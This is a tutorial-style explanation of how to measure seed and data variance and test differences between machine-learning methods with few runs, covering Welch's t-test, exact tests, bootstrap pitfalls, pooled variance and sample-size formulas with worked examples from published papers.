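In the 2021 measurements, the choice of data was the largest source of variance. Bouthillier and colleagues drew a new training set at random with replacement for each run and tested on the examples left out. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as this redrawing. In the medical paper, the standard deviation was also larger across three data splits (0.012) than across 20 data orders (0.005).

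Benchmarks usually fix the split so that everyone's scores are comparable. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) explains that its seed changes the initial weights, the starting point of the hyperparameter search and the shuffling, but not the split, because the split defines the benchmark. The paper finds little variation between seeds, but this is evidence only about training on those particular splits.

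Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The search for good ones is random, and most papers run it once. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated it 20 times for each of three search methods, with up to 200 trials per search and every other source of randomness fixed. The scores varied about as much as they did with new initial weights.

Results can vary more across untuned hyperparameter settings than across seeds. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) measures how much private training text a language model reveals. For the larger of its two models, under its loosest privacy setting, the standard deviation was 0.31 across seeds and 0.58 across hyperparameter configurations. This roughly two-to-one ratio doesn't carry over directly to a comparison of tuned methods, because the scores measure privacy rather than accuracy and the configurations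 are not the best from repeated searches.

### The test questions and the sampled answers

A test set is also a sample, so if a model answers a fraction p of its N questions correctly, that score estimates the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/N). This formula closely matched the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues saw when they redrew the data on their three classification tasks, so most of that spread probably came from the limited size of the test sets.

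*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports 34.3 ± 1.0 over three seeds on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions worth half a point each. The ±1.0 measures how much the score varies when the training is repeated and the questions stay the same. A single model's score would also vary across different sets of 198 questions, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (derived), and you can't measure that variation by running more training seeds.

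Language models add another source of variation when they pick each word at random from a probability distribution, because the same model then gets a different score when asked the same questions again. The standard deviation from this is at most √(p(1 − p)/N), or 3.4 points in the GPQA example, and averaging m answers per question divides it by √m (derived). Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, removes almost all of this variation.

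Repeated sampling takes little compute, so many papers report only that, but it can miss a larger source of variation. In the FID table, retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images did. Generating ten times as many images would have reduced the variation from sampling but not the variation from retraining. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proposes a general order in which changes to scoring add the least variation, changes to decoding add more, and changes to training add the most. That order is a sensible default, but it allows ties and doesn't specify how large each step is.

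### Why varying more sources helps

Many researchers expect that holding things fixed makes a comparison more precise. Bouthillier and colleagues show why it often does the opposite. Runs that share a split or a search result are correlated, and if ρ is the average correlation between them, the mean of k runs has variance:

v/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · v

Here v is the variance of a single run. As the number of runs grows, the first term shrinks and the second approaches ρv, which is the same floor as σ_F² above.

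They then tested how much precision is lost when some sources of variation stay fixed. The ideal procedure redid everything for each run, including the search. The alternative used one search and varied only some of the other sources in up to 100 runs. When only the initial weights varied, the average of 100 runs was about as precise as the average of two ideal runs on the most favourable task. The average of two ideal runs has variance σ²/2, so even there the fixed sources contributed about half of the total variance (derived). Varying the data split gave the precision of 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task, and varying everything except the search gave that of 2 to 100. The last option took 21 hours of computing for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure.

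"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, including the hyperparameter search if you have enough compute. This will usually increase the reported standard deviation, and it will make the mean more trustworthy. The paper also found that the average published improvement on its benchmarks was about two of these standard deviations, so the variation is not small compared with the gains.

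The 2021 estimates of how much each source varies are dated because the tasks used models that are small by today's standards. Later measurements do not always find that the test set is the largest source of variation. In the classifier study above, the seed standard deviation was larger than the test-set error with 20% of the data (1.59 against 1.23 points) and smaller with 50% (0.73 against 1.10).

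### Is a seed a hyperparameter?

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) objects to the usual practice for a different reason. Bethard treats the seed as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, because it is a setting that affects performance. The right procedure then depends on what the researcher wants to compare.

If the question is which architecture can produce the best model, researchers should tune the seed along with everything else, since training many models with random seeds produces "a bunch of suboptimal models". They can get a distribution of scores by resampling the test set and scoring the two best models on each resample. If the question is which architecture produces better models in general, the family to sample from includes models with every hyperparameter setting, and changing only the seed samples "a small biased slice of the family". Among 85 natural-language-processing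 papers from 2015 to 2021, Bethard counted 24 that compared methods by changing only the seed and 24 that used a single fixed seed.

The second half of this argument is strong, because three seeds at one learning rate can't show whether the baseline would have won at another. The privacy measurements support this, since results varied more between configurations than between seeds.

The first half is weaker, because a good learning rate tends to stay good when someone retrains on slightly different data, and there is little reason to expect that of a good seed. Bethard concedes that there is no intuitive explanation of why one seed beats another. In the FID experiment, ranking 25 seeds by two versions of the same metric gave a correlation of only 0.73, and 8 seeds moved by at least five places. *FewNLU* (2021), a benchmark for learning from few examples, had already taken the opposite position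 to Bethard's. It accepts searching over seeds to get the best possible performance, but recommends reporting the mean and standard deviation over seeds for a fair comparison of methods.

Bethard's two cases leave out a third question, which is whether one published recipe, with its published settings, beats another. Anyone who follows the recipe will keep the settings and draw a new seed, so varying only the seed samples the right set of models. Bethard comes close to this view in a footnote that accepts seed-only variation when the seed is the only hyperparameter. For tuned methods, the most useful distribution probably comes from rerunning the hyperparameter search, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend. Sampling across all settings would include many that no competent user would choose.

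### How large seed variation is now

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. They compared several training corpora and schedules with one run each, then retrained one configuration with three seeds. The seed changed the data order and the starting weights of the LoRA adapter, a small trainable add-on to the model. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 test questions, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured.

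They withdrew five conclusions. They kept one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point drop from a second training phase, which is based on 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair. It is a good example of the replication needed to detect an effect of that size in such noise.

The paper gives a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the runs are nearly identical, and the authors suspect that about one run in three fails, but one failure in three tries is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 1% and 91% (derived). A spread measured for accuracy doesn't apply to other metrics, since all three models reasoned in Greek and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

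Failures and successes can be much more lopsided than this. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues trained a language model with rewards assigned at random. In one set of 16 runs, the model started at 13.5% accuracy, gained 4.5 points on average and reached 80% in its best run. The best run accounts for about 66 of the 72 points gained, and the other fifteen gained roughly 0.4 points each on average (derived). Three runs drawn at random from the sixteen would include the best run 19% of the time. A mean ± standard deviation describes such results badly, and they do not follow the normal distribution that some of the derived figures assume.

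*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) separated noise in the evaluation from noise in the training. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Chanin first ran each metric of a standard benchmark suite five times on one fixed autoencoder. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the score for the steadiest metrics and 23% for the noisiest in the main results.

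Chanin then trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On 9 of 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. If the four variants were equally good, this would happen 37.5% of the time (derived), so the ranking on these metrics looks just like chance. One of these metrics varied by only 1.2% when Chanin reran it on the fixed autoencoder. Rerunning an evaluation can therefore reveal a noisy metric, but a metric that is stable across reruns can still rank the variants differently from seed to seed.

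### What counts as one run

A model that answers 1,000 questions gives 1,000 results, but they all come from one training run, so an unlucky run can make all of them worse. The **unit of replication** is what someone would have to repeat independently to test the claim again. For a claim about a training method, that is a complete training run, and each run contributes one score.

The standard correction for grouped data shows how much difference this makes. If m results share a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance of their mean is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the design effect:

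1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The Greek experiment's run-to-run standard deviation of 4.4 points at 74% accuracy corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.01. But with 1,000 questions, the design effect is 11, so one run estimates the method's accuracy about as precisely as 91 answers, each from a separately trained model. A million questions would raise the equivalent number of answers only to 100 (derived).

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error for one run is 1.7 points, and pooling the answers from three runs as if they were independent would reduce it to 1.0 points. The standard error calculated from the three run scores is 2.5 points (derived).

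This error can make an inconclusive difference look significant. In one comparison in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, the standard deviation between seeds was 5.1 times the half-width of the interval from resampling the test items. The difference was significant for the particular seeds used, but its interval included zero once it accounted for variation between five seeds.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that three seeds can hide how much results depend on the seed. They studied agents that save their answers to a memory and read them back later, and counted how often false records took over. The study involved no training. The seed chose the topic, and five language models ran on each seed. The seed seemed to explain 2.0% of the variance with three seeds, but 68.8% with nine. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.688 = 3.75, so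 five models on one seed provide as much information as 1.33 independent runs.

A later rerun of the control condition used 44 seeds. The five models' takeover rates had been 0.00, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00 with three seeds, and became 0.68, 0.71, 0.73, 0.82 and 1.00. The claimed rank correlation between how often a model copied false records early on and how often it took over also fell, from up to 0.98 to between 0.31 and 0.80. Differences between two conditions on the same seeds were much more stable, with a design effect of 1.14 to 1.47, and the verdicts on four interventions stayed the same with the new control.

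Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, are not separate runs either. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests using the variation among the last few checkpoints when retraining a large language model costs too much. That helps spot a noisy benchmark, but the checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their data order. To measure seed noise, the paper averages the last checkpoints of each run into one score and takes the standard deviation across runs, so each run counts as one observation.

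### Matching the runs to the claim

Write down the claim first, because it determines what a repetition would be.

| Claim | Vary between runs | May stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model beats that one on questions of this kind | Test questions, and the answers if the model samples them | The training |
| This recipe, with its published settings, beats that one on this benchmark | All randomness in training, and sampled answers | Split, settings |
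| The recipe would also win on new data from the same source | The above, plus the train/test split | Settings |
| This method beats that one after tuning both | The above, plus the hyperparameter search | Search budget and range of settings |

Someone who compares models through a company's interface can use only the first row, because they cannot retrain the models. For the last row, with 200 trials per search, three runs need about 600 trainings per method, compared with about 200 for a single search. A researcher without enough compute for that should still vary everything in the third row, state that the search ran once, and claim no more than the third row allows.

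The next step is to list every random choice in the code and check that the seed controls it. A quick test is to change the seed and compare the first few training batches, which would have exposed the shuffling mistake described earlier. Any standard deviation should then be calculated from one score per run, however many questions, checkpoints or sampled answers went into that score.

The spread between runs has to be measured in the same experiment as the comparison. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) measures how unevenly speech models treat different groups of speakers. On one measure, the smallest single-run difference that exceeded seed noise was 0.77 after the models were adapted on 460 hours of speech and 0.28 after 960 hours. Someone who used 0.77 as the threshold for the 960-hour models would have dismissed real differences.

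One run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts single-seed results for repeated speed measurements and for averages over many prompts, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy from training. This distinction is sound if the claim is about the system that was measured. However, because every prompt went to the same trained model, a small spread across prompts can't show that the spread across seeds must also be small, though the guide argues that it can.

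## Testing the difference between two methods with few runs

The overlap rules compare the gap between two means with how much single runs vary. A significance test compares the gap with the uncertainty in that gap, which shrinks as researchers add runs. Readers can do this test from a published table, using only each method's mean, standard deviation and number of runs.

### Welch's t-test, step by step

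Student's two-sample t-test pools the two standard deviations into one estimate, which makes sense only if both methods have the same variance. Welch's t-test keeps them separate. *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer on comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, recommends Welch's test because two different algorithms rarely have the same variance.

The Floyd-Warshall row of *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* is a good test case because its spreads are so unequal. The PGN scored 28.76 ± 0.51 and the MPNN 26.74 ± 1.77. Assuming three runs each, the calculation goes as follows:

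1. Square each standard deviation and divide by the number of runs. This gives a = 0.51²/3 = 0.087 for the PGN and b = 1.77²/3 = 1.044 for the MPNN.
2. Add them and take the square root to get the standard error of the gap, √1.131 = 1.063.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: t = 2.02/1.063 = 1.90.
4. Calculate the degrees of freedom, (a + b)² / (a²/(n₁ − 1) + b²/(n₂ − 1)) = 1.279/0.549 = 2.33.
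5. Look up the two-sided p-value for t = 1.90 with 2.33 degrees of freedom, which is 0.18.

The `ttest_ind_from_stats` function in Python's SciPy library does all five steps with `equal_var=False`. The degrees of freedom are close to 2 because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the MPNN, whose three runs give only 2. Student's t-test would use 4 and give p = 0.13.

Here are the same steps for the three CLRS-30 rows that the one-SD margin rule counts as wins (all derived):

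| Task | Gap | t | Degrees of freedom | p | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 0.98 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.02 | 0.26 to 1.70 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 2.02 | 1.90 | 2.33 | 0.18 | −1.99 to 6.03 |
| LCS Length | 1.06 | 1.76 | 2.17 | 0.21 | −1.34 to 3.46 |

Only Bellman-Ford shows a significant difference at the 5% level. If the benchmark's standard deviations were computed with divisor n instead of n − 1, the correct values are 22% larger and the p-value for Bellman-Ford rises to 0.036.

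Welch's test is slightly too cautious with three runs per method. If the two methods have the same σ, t follows Student's curve with 4 degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 2.78. Welch's threshold lies between 2.78 and 4.30, depending on how unequal the two sample standard deviations are. Averaged over all possible ratios of these standard deviations, the false-positive rate is 3.5% instead of 5% (derived). This extra caution is worth accepting because Welch's test protects against unequal spreads. If one method gets the same score on every run and the other varies, the false-positive rate is exactly 5% for Welch's test and 10.9% for Student's (derived).

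### The interval for the difference

The last column of the table is more useful than the p-values. It gives the gap plus or minus the 5% threshold times the standard error. For Floyd-Warshall, the threshold at 2.33 degrees of freedom is 3.77, so the interval is 2.02 ± 4.01. The data are compatible with the PGN being anywhere from 2 points worse to 6 points better. For Bellman-Ford, the PGN is probably ahead, by anywhere from a quarter of a point to 1.7 points.

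When both methods have the same standard deviation s, the half-width is 2.27 s with three runs each, 1.46 s with five and 0.94 s with ten (derived), the same as the smallest significant gap used for Corotto's bars. For example, if a table reports a standard deviation of 0.5 for each of two methods with three runs each, a lead of less than about 1.1 points does not settle which is better.

### When the baseline is a single published score

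Researchers often train their own method several times but take the baseline's score from someone else's paper. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *REALGUARD*. Their system is a set of language models, in three sizes, that flag harmful requests and responses. They trained each size with three seeds and used a one-sample t-test to compare the three mean F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) with the single score of GuardReasoner, an earlier safeguard. At the smallest size, the gain was 1.21 points (t = 12.63, p = 0.006, 95% interval 0.80 to 1.62).

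Liu and colleagues state that the test treats GuardReasoner's score as a fixed number. Each REALGUARD model starts training from the GuardReasoner checkpoint of the same size, so the test shows that further training improved that particular checkpoint. Treating the score as fixed suits that claim well.

A one-sample t-test doesn't suit the claim that one training method beats another, because it treats GuardReasoner's score as fixed, and that score would have been different if someone had trained the model again. If GuardReasoner's scores vary from run to run as much as REALGUARD's, the standard error of the gap is s√(1 + 1/3) instead of s√(1/3), which is twice as large. The t statistics for the three sizes then fall from 12.6, 15.6 and 14.1 to 6.3, 7.8 and 7.1, and the p-values rise to between 0.016 and 0.024. After the correction that Liu and colleagues apply for running three tests, all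 three p-values are 0.048 (derived). The gains remain significant at the 0.05 level, but only narrowly, and only if the assumption about GuardReasoner's spread is right, which can't be checked from a single score.

Three new runs against one baseline run give an interval of ± 4.97 s (derived), more than twice as wide as the interval from three runs of each. Rerunning the baseline is usually the best use of extra compute.

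### Exact tests and the smallest p-value they can give

A permutation test does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If the two methods' scores come from the same distribution, the labels "method A" and "method B" are arbitrary. The researcher lists every way to split the six scores into two groups of three, calculates the gap in means for each split, and finds the share of splits with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

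With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to split the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, swapping the two groups gives an equally extreme split, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2/20 = 0.10. The rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) test replaces the scores with their ranks and has the same minimum p-value, as do exact versions of any other test that compares the two groups this way.

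For paired runs, the equivalent is the sign-flip test. If the methods are equally good, each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so n pairs give 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. With three pairs there are eight patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25.

| Runs per method | Lowest p, permutation or rank-sum test | Lowest p, sign-flip test on pairs |
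|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The two groups can differ in size. Three baseline runs and five runs of a new method can be split in 56 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.036. This helps when the baseline takes a lot of compute to run. With three runs of each method, a one-sided test can reach a p-value of exactly 0.05, but only if the author committed to the direction in advance and every run of the new method beats every baseline run.

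The Bellman-Ford results show how much the normality assumption contributes to the p-value. Three numbers with standard deviation s can lie at most 1.15 s from their mean, so the PGN's worst run scored at least 92.60 and the MPNN's best run at most 92.33. Every PGN run therefore beat every MPNN run, and both exact tests give p = 0.10 whatever the individual scores were (derived). Welch's test gives p = 0.02 from the same data because it also uses the distance between the groups, which is informative only if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

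Henderson and colleagues also suggested the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. In their tutorial, Colas and colleagues advise against using it to compare algorithms because it can't establish which one is better.

### Why a bootstrap of three runs is too narrow

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and recording how much the mean varies. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it relies on the sample resembling the distribution it came from, and three scores rarely do.

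A bootstrap of three scores has 27 equally likely resamples. One of them, or 3.7%, consists of three copies of the lowest score. Because 3.7% is more than 2.5%, the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is the lowest run, and by the same argument the upper end is the highest run. The interval misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens in a quarter of experiments. A "95%" bootstrap interval from three runs therefore contains the true mean 75% of the time (derived).

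A bootstrap test gives too many false positives with few runs, for two reasons. It effectively divides by n instead of n − 1, which makes the standard error 18% too small with three runs. It also doesn't allow for a badly estimated σ, as the t distribution does with its wider tails. If the resampled gaps between two equally good methods are roughly normal, the test gives a false positive in about 18% of comparisons with three runs each, 12% with five, 8% with ten and 6% with twenty (derived).

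Experiments on real runs gave similar results. The Colas tutorial took 42 runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running robot. For each group size from 2 to 21, it repeatedly drew two groups at random and counted how often a test falsely found a difference between them. The bootstrap's false-positive rate was around 10% for groups smaller than ten, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. The tutorial recommends at least 20 runs for a bootstrap test, and a threshold stricter than 0.05 even for Welch's.

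*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reached a similar result with 200 runs of one agent. It drew 10,000 small sets of runs and checked how often their 95% intervals contained the value calculated from all 200. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow. The paper still recommends the bootstrap for scores averaged over many tasks, where there are more runs to resample, but describes it as less useful for a single task with few runs.

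### Shared seeds and paired analysis

If both methods use the same seeds, a researcher can subtract the scores seed by seed and analyse the differences. Anything that affects both methods equally then cancels. When both have the standard deviation σ and the correlation between their scores is r, the variance of one difference is:

2σ²(1 − r)

The difference between two scores has variance 2σ²(1 − r) if the runs are paired, where r is the correlation between paired scores, and 2σ² if they are not. But three pairs give only 2 degrees of freedom, compared with 4 for six separate scores. This raises the 5% threshold for t from 2.78 to 4.30, a factor of 1.55. The paired interval is therefore narrower only if 1.55 × √(1 − r) is below 1, which means r must be above 0.58. The break-even correlation is 0.31 with five pairs and 0.14 with ten (all derived).

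Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Different architectures turn the same random numbers into unrelated initial weights, and even methods that start from identical weights can diverge quickly.

*Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of every run, which provides the data to check this. Its method, TG-IES, saves compute by skipping the backward pass for training images whose loss has settled. The paper compares TG-IES with ordinary full training and two versions of an earlier method, IES, in eight settings with three seeds each. All methods with the same seed shared initial weights and data order.

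The correlation between the accuracy of TG-IES and that of full training ranged from −1.00 to 0.95 across the eight settings. It averaged −0.2 and was above 0.58 in only two of them (derived). The two training procedures probably drift apart once TG-IES starts skipping images, after epoch 30. The table compares paired intervals, as published, with Welch intervals calculated from the same runs:

| Accuracy of TG-IES minus that of | r | Paired 95% interval | Welch 95% interval (derived) |
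|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, main setting | 0.95 | −0.59 to 0.23 | −0.78 to 0.41 |
| IES as described in its paper, main setting | −0.91 | −1.09 to 1.09 | −0.58 to 0.58 |
| Full training, Adam optimiser | −1.00 | −0.87 to −0.06 | −0.66 to −0.26 |

Pairing narrowed the first interval and roughly doubled the width of the other two. The correlations are mostly noise. If the true correlation is zero, three pairs produce a sample correlation beyond ±0.9 in 29% of experiments (derived), so three pairs are too few to tell whether pairing will help. Researchers should choose between the paired and unpaired intervals before seeing the results, because calculating both and reporting the narrower one raises the false-win rate.

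Pairing is more promising when the runs differ in something that strongly affects both methods, such as the train/test split.

### Two papers that report exact tests on three pairs

Shoeb and colleagues report a t interval with 2 degrees of freedom and an exact sign test for each comparison. In the main setting, TG-IES skipped 4.61 percentage points more backward passes than IES, with an interval of 4.00 to 5.22. The t statistic is about 33, which corresponds to p = 0.0009 (derived), but the sign test gives p = 0.25. TG-IES also scored lower than full training in all three seeds, by 0.18 points on average. The interval for that difference includes zero, and the sign test again gives p = 0.25. The sign test can't distinguish the clear difference from the doubtful one because all three seeds differ in the same direction in both comparisons.

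The paper rightly notes that 0.25 is the lowest p-value the sign test can give with three seeds, and it doesn't call any result significant at a level the design can't reach. It is less careful with its accuracy results. Two of the 24 accuracy intervals exclude zero, and the paper describes both as real, if small, effects. About one in twenty 95% intervals excludes zero when there is no difference, so one of the two could easily be chance. The Adam result in the table above is the more convincing of the two, with p = 0.004 from Welch's test (derived).

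In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) ran a pilot experiment on choosing training data for a language model. They trained one version on examples where several automatic judges disagreed and another on randomly chosen examples, and a separate judge scored both. With three paired seeds, the version trained on disagreements scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002.

The mean difference is 0.0233 and the standard deviation is 0.0185, so the standard error is 0.0107 and the 95% interval is −0.023 to 0.069. For the exact test, Afrin and Shihab flip the signs of the three differences in all eight ways. Only the original signs and their complete reversal give a mean at least this far from zero, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. The paired t-test gives p = 0.16 (derived). Afrin and Shihab conclude that the pilot neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one, which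 is correct because the interval includes both zero and important benefits.

The same arithmetic applies to the common informal argument that a method won "in all three seeds". If two methods are equally good, one or the other will win all three in a quarter of experiments. *ε-SegFormer* (Amidi, RahnamaiKordasiabi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to label structures in microscope images, and during training it hides the image patch that the network has to classify. Leaving the patch visible lowered the score in all three seeds, by 0.018, 0.004 and 0.001, but the paired t-test gives p = 0.28 (derived). The evidence for giving the network a wider view of the image is much stronger. That change raised the score in all 18 pairs across six configurations, and the three pairs for the final configuration alone give p = 0.01 (derived).

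### Scores that are not normal

Three scores are too few to show whether a method's scores are normally distributed, so the evidence has to come from other experiments. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found approximately normal scores in both of its experiments that kept the hyperparameters fixed. However, the scores from the 42 DDPG runs seemed to have two peaks, and the Colas tutorial suggests this is why the false positive rate of Welch's test slightly exceeded 5%. The tutorial's evidence comes from only one algorithm on one task.

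If two methods have the same skewed score distribution and the same number of runs, the skew cancels in the gap between them, so the gap is distributed symmetrically around zero. The skew does not cancel when only one method's scores are skewed or when the baseline is a fixed number. The runs with random rewards described earlier are an extreme case of skew, because a sample of three would usually miss the one run that produced most of the gain.

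Failed runs cause a different problem. Suppose that a run either works, with very little variation in its score, or fails and loses D points. Comparing two groups of three runs then gives a few simple cases:

- If one method has no failures and the other has one, the gap is D/3 and its standard error is also D/3, so t = 1.
- If one method has no failures and the other has two, t = 2, still far below the threshold of 4.30.
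- If one method has no failures and the other has three, t is enormous.

False positives therefore remain rare. If both methods fail a third of the time, Welch's test finds a difference in about 2.5% of comparisons. But if one method never fails and the other fails a third of the time, the test detects the difference in average score in only about 5% of experiments (all derived). In such an experiment, there is a 30% chance that neither method fails in any of its three runs.

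The t-test is the wrong test here because the mean mixes how many runs failed with how well the working runs scored. It is better to report the two separately. An exact test of the failure counts won't help with three runs either, since even three failures against none give p = 0.10. Researchers should also define a failure before looking at the scores. Otherwise they can drop an inconvenient baseline run, or a bad run of the new method, by calling it a crash.

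Some researchers prefer the median because a few extreme runs barely affect it. For any continuous distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of three runs contains the true median 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes at least six runs (derived). *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) tests several ways to build intervals for medians and other quantiles, using simulations with at least ten runs. It finds that intervals for quantiles near the tails become more reliable as the number of runs grows.

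### Borrowing the spread from earlier runs

Intervals from three runs are wide mainly because three runs give a poor estimate of σ. Researchers often have more data for estimating it, such as dozens of baseline runs from developing the new method, or a few runs each of many configurations of one system.

Bayesian estimation is a natural way to use this. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is known before the new data arrive, and updates it. Suppose that earlier runs gave a standard deviation σ₀ based on ν₀ degrees of freedom. If both methods have the same σ and the prior on their means is flat, the updated variance is an average weighted by degrees of freedom:

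s_b² = (ν₀σ₀² + 2s₁² + 2s₂²) / (ν₀ + 4)

The 95% interval for the difference is the gap plus or minus t × s_b × √(2/3), where t is the threshold for ν₀ + 4 degrees of freedom. Twelve earlier degrees of freedom (ν₀ = 12) lower t from 2.78 to 2.12, which makes the interval 24% narrower for the same standard deviation (derived).

Amidi and colleagues trained each of the eight ε-SegFormer configurations with three seeds. Two of the configurations differ only in how many neighbouring patches the final classifier reads. The larger neighbourhood scored 0.8903 ± 0.0073 and the smaller 0.8808 ± 0.0041, a gap of 0.0095. Those six runs alone give a 95% interval of 0.0095 ± 0.0134. The other six configurations have a standard deviation of 0.0067 with twelve degrees of freedom. Including them gives s_b = 0.0065 and narrows the interval to ± 0.0113, or −0.002 to 0.021. The probability that the larger neighbourhood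 is truly better is about 95% (derived).

Amidi and colleagues use the same pooled value of 0.0065 more simply. They don't treat gaps below 0.005 between three-seed means as real, and they note that this threshold is one standard error, not a significance test. Two equally good configurations would differ by more than 0.005 in about 35% of comparisons (derived), so the threshold is only useful for dismissing small gaps.

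Borrowing works only if σ is similar across the runs. The eight standard deviations ranged from 0.0010 to 0.0105, but with three runs each, that range is not strong evidence against a common σ. If all eight configurations had a σ of 0.0065, at least one would show a standard deviation of 0.0010 or less 17% of the time (derived). Earlier runs on another dataset, model size or amount of training data would be a much weaker basis for estimating σ.

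The flat prior on the means deserves more scrutiny than the prior on σ, because it makes a huge difference between two configurations as plausible as a tiny one. In the ε-SegFormer data, an analysis of variance gives F = 1.20, where noise alone would give about 1, so the eight means differ hardly more than they would by chance. A standard correction is to shrink each gap by multiplying it by 1 − 1/F, here 0.17. The expected difference between the two neighbourhood sizes then falls from 0.0095 to 0.0016, and the probability that the larger one is better drops from 95% to about 77% (derived). Eight configurations give only a rough estimate of the shrinkage factor, but the drop is large enough to matter. Anyone who reports a Bayesian probability should state both priors and show how the answer changes with a more sceptical one.

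### Which analysis to use

The right choice depends mostly on which runs are available and on what they share.

| Situation | Recommended analysis |
|---|---|
| Only a published mean, standard deviation and number of runs for each method | Welch's t-test, with the 95% interval for the difference |
| Three runs of each method, with individual scores | Print all six scores and use Welch's test. An exact test can't reach 5%. |
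| Four or more runs of each method, and doubts about normality | A permutation test on the means, alongside the Welch interval |
| Three shared seeds, but the same split for every run | Welch's test, unless earlier runs show a correlation above 0.58 |
| A new train/test split for each pair of runs | A paired t-test, chosen in advance, preferably with five or more pairs |
| A single published score for the baseline | Rerun the baseline. If that is impossible, use ± 4.97 s for three new runs and state the assumption about the baseline's spread. |
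| Some runs fail outright | Report the number of failures and the scores of working runs separately, and run more seeds |
| Many earlier runs of the same system on the same task | Borrow their standard deviation, and say which runs it came from |
| Fewer than 20 runs on a single task | Avoid the bootstrap |

Welch's test is the default for three runs because the alternatives either can't reach the usual significance threshold or give false positives too often. It still relies on an assumption that you can't check with only three runs, so a p-value just below 0.05 is weaker evidence than it appears.

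## Choosing how many seeds to run

Before training, you can calculate how many runs a comparison is likely to need. The number depends on the smallest true difference worth detecting (Δ), the run-to-run standard deviation (σ), the significance level (usually 5%) and the power (usually 80%).

### The sample-size formula

Suppose for now that you know σ. With n runs per method, the gap between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and a two-sided 5% test calls the gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If one method is truly better by Δ, the measured gap follows a normal curve centred on Δ, and 80% of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The test has 80% power if its threshold falls exactly on that point, so Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

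n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

Here z₁ is the value for significance (1.96 for 5%) and z₂ is the value for power (0.84 for 80%). These values give n of about 16/d², where d is the gap in SD units, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. Raising the power to 90% takes a third more runs. Keeping 80% power but using a threshold of p < 0.01, which some competitions require, takes about 50% more (derived).

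The formula gives slightly too few runs because nobody knows σ exactly. A real test uses s instead, and its threshold is higher than 1.96 (2.78 with three runs each). The exact calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes how the t statistic varies when there is a real difference. This table compares the two (all derived, for Student's t-test):

| Runs per method | Gap detected with 80% power, exact | Same gap from the formula | Chance of detecting a 1σ gap |
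|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.07σ | 2.29σ | 16% |
| 5 | 2.02σ | 1.77σ | 29% |
| 10 | 1.32σ | 1.25σ | 56% |
| 17 | 0.99σ | 0.96σ | 81% |
| 30 | 0.74σ | 0.72σ | 97% |
| 64 | 0.50σ | 0.50σ | over 99% |

For about ten runs or more, adding one run per method to the formula's answer corrects it. With three runs, Welch's test requires a slightly larger gap than the table shows. But each added run increases its power, while making the no-overlap rule less likely to detect a 1σ gap.

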